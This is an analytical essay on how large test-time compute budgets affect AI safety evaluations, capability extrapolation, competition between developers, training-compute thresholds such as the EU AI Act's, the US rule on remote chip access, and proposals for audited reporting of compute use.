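A developer may sell a model in a mode that uses more compute than the mode it tested. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but uses more parallel test-time compute. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI generally treats the standard version's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's (OpenAI, 2026). It tests Pro separately when it judges that the extra compute could make a real difference to the risks or to the safeguards the model needs.

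The approach is reasonable for most purposes, given the Pro version's small lead on Epoch AI's index. Using short runs to predict what an agent could do in three weeks is harder, because the agent may keep building on its own work in ways that no short run would show.

Underestimating a model does less harm if its developer takes precautions anyway. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its strongest safeguards so far. A company that would apply those safeguards whether the model succeeded in 4% or 16% of attacks needs an exact figure only if a higher score would lead it to delay the release or keep the model private.

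In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed that developers update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use of large compute budgets. These company policies set out what a developer will do when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability.

The compute budget can also affect thresholds for the pace of progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses this threshold when overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation of that research is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

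Suppose the earlier rate was ten points a year on some index, and tests with small budgets show a current rate of 15, which is below the threshold. With larger budgets, the trend might be 60% steeper, as in AISI's cyber tests, making the current rate 24 points a year, well above the threshold. The earlier models would also need retesting with the larger budgets, but if they gained little from extra compute, the earlier rate would hardly change.

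### Reporting a curve and extending it

Brown, AISI, and McFadyen and colleagues all recommend publishing capability curves instead of single scores. AISI also plots how reliably a model succeeds and how hard a task it can complete at each compute budget. This helps distinguish a weak model from one that had too little compute. McFadyen and colleagues add that evaluators should describe their set-up and compare successive models over the same wide range of budgets.

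But a curve covers only the budgets that someone has tested, so evaluators have to extrapolate to estimate what would happen beyond them. AISI is developing methods to do this, and the following example shows why it is difficult.

Suppose a model breaks into 1% of test systems with 100,000 tokens per attempt and 4% with ten million. One evaluator assumes that the success rate doubles with each tenfold increase in tokens, which gives 16% at a billion tokens. Another assumes that it rises by 1.5 percentage points each time, which gives 7%. The developer plans to delay the release if the rate would exceed 10% at a billion tokens, so the decision depends on which assumption it uses.

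| Tokens per attempt | Success rate if it doubles each time | Success rate if it rises 1.5 points each time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 2% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 4% | 4% |
| 100 million | 8% | 5.5% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 7% |

Up to ten million tokens, the two formulas' predictions differ by at most about half a percentage point. With 500 attempts at one million tokens, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the results could easily fit both formulas. The end of the tested range doesn't help either, because between five and ten million tokens one formula predicts about four additional successes in 500 attempts and the other about two. But at a billion tokens, one prediction is well above the developer's limit and the other is below it.

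Additional cheap runs could help choose between the formulas. With about 3,500 attempts at one million tokens each, the half-point gap would be twice the standard error. That would take 3.5 billion tokens and cost $3,500 at $1 per million.

Neither formula allows for an extrapolation ceiling. If N is ten million tokens and the model doesn't extrapolate, its success rate will stay at 4%, however well one of the formulas fits the results below N. The evaluators could only find this out by testing beyond N. A hundred attempts at a billion tokens each would cost about $100,000 and produce around 16 successes if the first formula holds, seven if the second does and four if the curve goes flat. That would be enough attempts to tell 16% from 4%, but not 7% from 4%.

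Evaluators could check their forecasting methods on older models, since they already have some high-budget results for those models. But a method that worked for models with low ceilings could underestimate the capabilities of the first model with a high one, and in a safety test an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

A cautious developer could act on the highest reasonable prediction, which is 16% in this example, but this would raise a false alarm whenever the curve turns out to be flatter. The developer could reduce false alarms by making a few very long runs on the most worrying tasks, instead of giving every task the same amount of compute.

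### Deciding how much compute is enough

AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets that give a reliable picture of a model. It checks whether more compute still lets the model solve harder tasks. If not, evaluators don't need to spend more.

The check can fail when there is a long gap between an easy task and the next harder one. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who looked only at completed attacks would have found a success rate of zero at both 10 and 20 million tokens, and might have concluded that more compute was useless. Counting completed steps would have avoided that mistake, but few real attacks have so many clear milestones to count. Using tasks of many different lengths would also help.

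Company frameworks could instead base the budget on what a realistic attacker might spend. A budget in dollars would buy more tokens as prices fell, but a budget in tokens would have to be raised to keep up. A developer could also commit to testing at a multiple of N, such as 100N, which would give the model room to extrapolate.

A written budget would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient stopping point after seeing the results. It could also become a target, because if every company tested at 100 million tokens, nobody would have much reason to test at a billion. Requiring companies to report the slope at the end of the range as well as the score would help, because a steeply rising curve could then trigger a longer test.

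Another option is to base limits on a measurement that doesn't involve a token budget. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Developers would agree on limits based on several measurements, including pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. They would not cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports work on shared measures of this kind but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

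Measuring a model's loss doesn't require choosing how long to let it think. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so two models could have the same loss even if one stopped improving at N and the other continued to 1,000N. This possibility is worth taking seriously because METR suggests that models differ in how well they use output tokens. Loss could therefore help evaluators decide which models need closer testing, but it cannot replace tests with large amounts of test-time compute.

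Evaluators can also keep their longest tests running after a release. If an agent succeeds in the sixth week, the developer of a closed model can still tighten its safeguards or restrict access. By then, attackers will have had the model for six weeks, but no longer than the evaluators. For an open-weight model, the long tests have to finish before release.

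## Competition between developers and rules based on training compute

Tillman thinks compute extrapolation changes the race between AI developers, and that companies are probably tracking it while outsiders can hardly see it. One way to reconstruct the argument is to consider how compute extrapolation would affect a developer with spare chips, a rival with fewer chips, and a model that anyone can download.

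Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) uses a rule of thumb that ten times the test-time compute is equivalent to 10^0.7 times, or about five times, the compute in initial training. Training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so each tenfold increase in test-time compute is equivalent to about a year of that growth. Beyond N, the extrapolation slope reduces the benefit, and with a slope of 0.5 a tenfold increase is equivalent to only half a year. The rule is rough, since estimates of the exponent in the underlying studies range from 0.5 to 1. It may also overstate the benefit, because OpenAI's Pro models were less than three months ahead of the standard versions on Epoch AI's index.

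### Capabilities that a developer keeps to itself

A developer might sell access to a model at up to N compute per task but run it at 1,000N on a few problems of its own. If the model keeps improving with a slope of 1, those runs are worth about three years' growth in training compute. If the ceiling is 3, the advantage shrinks to about six months. A company's products are therefore a fair guide to what its models can do if the ceiling is low, but could greatly understate it if the ceiling is high.

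A developer with too few chips might not sell the larger runs. Ord cites an estimate from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. At 1,000 times the compute per task, the same chips could handle only thousands of tasks at once, and the developer might prefer to use them for its own research. Ord also worries that companies could greatly improve their best models without anyone outside knowing, which would leave the public and lawmakers unprepared.

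However, customers can often buy large amounts of compute. A rival can pay for longer runs to measure where a commercial model stops improving, even if it can't tell how far that point lies beyond N. A developer therefore needs something that customers can't buy to keep a lead hidden, such as an unreleased model, a private method for running groups of agents or a budget above the limit for customers. Unreleased models give developers a private lead even without extrapolation, but a high ceiling would widen it.

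A high ceiling could also make developers more suspicious of one another. A company that knows what its own model can do at 1,000N may assume that its rivals' models have similar hidden capabilities, and hurry to stay ahead. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it has happened.

### A rival with fewer chips

Suppose two developers have equally good models, but one can use 1,000N of compute on a hard task and the other only 100N. If the ceiling is 50, both models stop improving at 50N and neither developer has an advantage. If the ceiling is above 1,000, the extra compute helps. For example, if scores rise by 15 points per tenfold increase in compute below N, a slope of 0.5 means they rise by 7.5 points per tenfold increase above N. The developer with more compute would then score 7.5 points higher, which could decide who solves an important problem first.

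The poorer developer can narrow the gap by concentrating its compute on fewer problems. Ord points out that developers can use 1,000 times the normal compute on one hard problem and the normal amount on everything else, whereas a larger training run makes every task more expensive. A company with a tenth of its rival's chips could match the rival's compute on each of ten problems while the rival works on a hundred.

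Extra chips also do little to speed up a single chain of thought, so a developer needs many agents that work well together to use a whole data centre on one problem. The advantage of having more chips therefore depends mainly on how much compute groups of agents can use before they stop improving, and the evidence is weakest on this point. If only single agents keep improving with more compute than they used in training, a small developer that starts a long run early could beat a large one that starts late.

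Extrapolation could even help the poorer company, which could train on shorter tasks and use its largest test-time compute budgets only for a few important problems. This would save money only while such problems were few because, as Redwood Research notes, test-time compute must be paid for with each use, unlike training.

### Open-weight models after release

Once a developer releases a model's parameters, other people decide how much compute to give it. They can rent chips instead of buying them. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's strength in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

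Ord thinks a shift to test-time compute makes open-weight models less important, because users have to pay for performance that would otherwise have come from training. Stolen parameters lose value for the same reason. This argument is convincing when applied to someone who wants to serve millions of users, but much less so when applied to an attacker with one target, who needs only one successful run.

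If an open-weight model has a ceiling of 5, an attacker who uses more than 5N of test-time compute gets only more attempts. If the ceiling is 1,000, the attacker can keep getting better results far beyond the budgets tested before release. The model could also catch up with stronger closed models. By Ord's rule, a model trained with a tenth as much compute as the leading model could match it by using about 27 times the test-time compute, assuming a slope of 1. The leader would stay ahead only on tasks where its users also paid for larger test-time budgets.

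The ceiling can also rise after release, because anyone can add software such as Wu and colleagues' summary loop, and the original developer cannot stop them. That loop helped an open model even without further training.

Waiting is often cheaper than paying for a very large run. In the analysis on MIRI's website, Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad AI index fell 73-fold a year at the median, or 27-fold by a weighted average that leaves out one outlying group. At those rates, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost between about $140 and $370 in a year. Portilla tracks the cheapest model that reaches each score, so much of the saving comes from switching to newer models.

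### Rules with a limit on training compute

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for capability because they can estimate it before a model is finished and without testing the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The initial training of the large DeepSeek-V4 took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 3% below the threshold, not counting any fine-tuning.

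Ord argues that test-time scaling could stop this approach from working. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual test-time compute could perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP. The next table uses Ord's rule to estimate how much test-time compute smaller models would need to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. It assumes the larger model runs at N, all the models have the same N, and the slope stays constant.

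| Training compute | Multiple of N needed with a slope of 1 | Multiple of N needed with a slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 27 | 720 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 720 | About 520,000 |
| 10²² FLOP | About 19,000 | About 370 million |

A model just below the training-compute threshold could match models just above it if it kept improving with slightly more test-time compute than it used in training. Models far below the threshold would have to improve faster with added test-time compute, and reach a higher ceiling, than any model has been shown to, so the threshold still separates most small models from the most capable ones.

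Portilla similarly concludes that test-time scaling weakens training-compute thresholds but does not completely break them. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget. Portilla also infers from the plateaus in the data that a given amount of training compute limits how much more test-time compute can add. This inference is the weakest step in the argument, because the token budgets were small and the data leave out repeated sampling. The limit would rise if performance plateaued at a higher level.

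Regulators could respond by lowering the training-compute threshold. Assuming a slope of 1, it would have to fall to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to cover models that could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model by running at 10N, and to about 8 × 10²² FLOP to cover those that could do so at 1,000N. The second threshold would cover many more models, most of them harmless. Ord suggests using a lower threshold only for models trained to benefit from large amounts of test-time compute, but admits that this would complicate the rule. Counting test-time compute directly would be even harder, because the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

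MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed much stricter limits as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also prohibit post-training, the stage that includes RLVR, above 10²³ FLOP. For a model that uses 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the post-training limit allows about ten million attempts of 100,000 tokens, but only 1,000 attempts of a billion tokens, not counting the compute used for updates. A developer could stay within this limit by training the model on short tasks and relying on it to extrapolate to long ones.

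Portilla is more concerned that developers could use answers generated with a lot of test-time compute as training data, which could improve a model's successor without much more training compute. Generating a trillion tokens at 10¹¹ FLOP each takes 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Portilla finds that smaller, cheaper models make this increasingly practical, but the data don't show whether companies are training on such answers.

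### The US rule on overseas data centres

Some rules, including a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, also cover the compute that companies use to run models. Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced American chips, but before the rule they could legally rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August 2026 a US agency was investigating these rentals, following the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

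The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new rule, which is meant to limit "training or running" advanced models. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau will decide on applications case by case, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

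Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together could perform 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at peak with 8-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, they would take more than six months to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

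Running at only 10% of peak speed and using 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the same chips could process about 130 billion tokens a day, enough for 130 tasks of a billion tokens each. The rule therefore restricts large training runs and mass-market services much more than it restricts a few long runs on important problems. Those long runs add little if ceilings are low, but if ceilings are high, the rule still allows some of the most valuable uses of a model.

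The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and share their work. A large training run needs fast links between its chips, but agents working on separate problems can run without them. A company might therefore be able to rent smaller amounts of compute in several unlinked centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of findings from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese developers may move their training to China and run their models overseas.

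The rule could help officials find out who is renting chips, since data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. But the amount of compute a customer rents doesn't show whether it runs a million short tasks or a few enormous ones, or how large its training tasks were. The limit depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on which model it runs, so a European company renting American chips to run a Chinese open-weight model would seem to fall outside it.

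### Audited reports on how companies use compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that AI developers publish how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. Developers would then shift compute from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, though they are not very confident in the details.

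Each company would log all its computing jobs. When staff or internal agents use a model, the log would record the chips, the time, the model, the number of tokens, whether the results feed into training and, usually, a transcript. If every training attempt had its own entry, an auditor could calculate N and compare it with the largest internal jobs to see whether the company was using its models at 10N or 1,000N. Outsiders currently can't find this out.

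But one entry could cover an entire training run and hide the size of the attempts within it. An example on the proposal's website lists a single research job of 96,000 GPU-hours. The required fields also don't include a score, so an auditor could see that a job used 1,000N but would need the transcripts or separate tests to learn whether the model was still improving at the end.

The public would learn much less, because the regular reports would mostly give shares of total compute. In one example, 64% goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Two companies could publish identical shares even if one ran millions of small tasks and the other a few thousand huge ones. Publishing the size of the largest internal jobs as a multiple of N would help distinguish them without requiring either company to reveal N.

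A company could also hide large runs within the margin of error. Larsen and Dean think their basic method is too easy to cheat for verifying a slowdown, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have the equivalent of 60,000 unaccounted for. On the assumptions used for the US rule, that would be enough to handle about 10,000 billion-token tasks per day.

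The proposed shift in compute could make extrapolation easier for outsiders to observe. In another of the proposal's examples, the share of compute used to serve customers rises to 51%. With more chips available, a company could sell larger test-time compute budgets, and outsiders could then test how far its models keep improving. Internal runs that help develop new models would count towards the cap, so the company would have to choose between those runs and other experiments.
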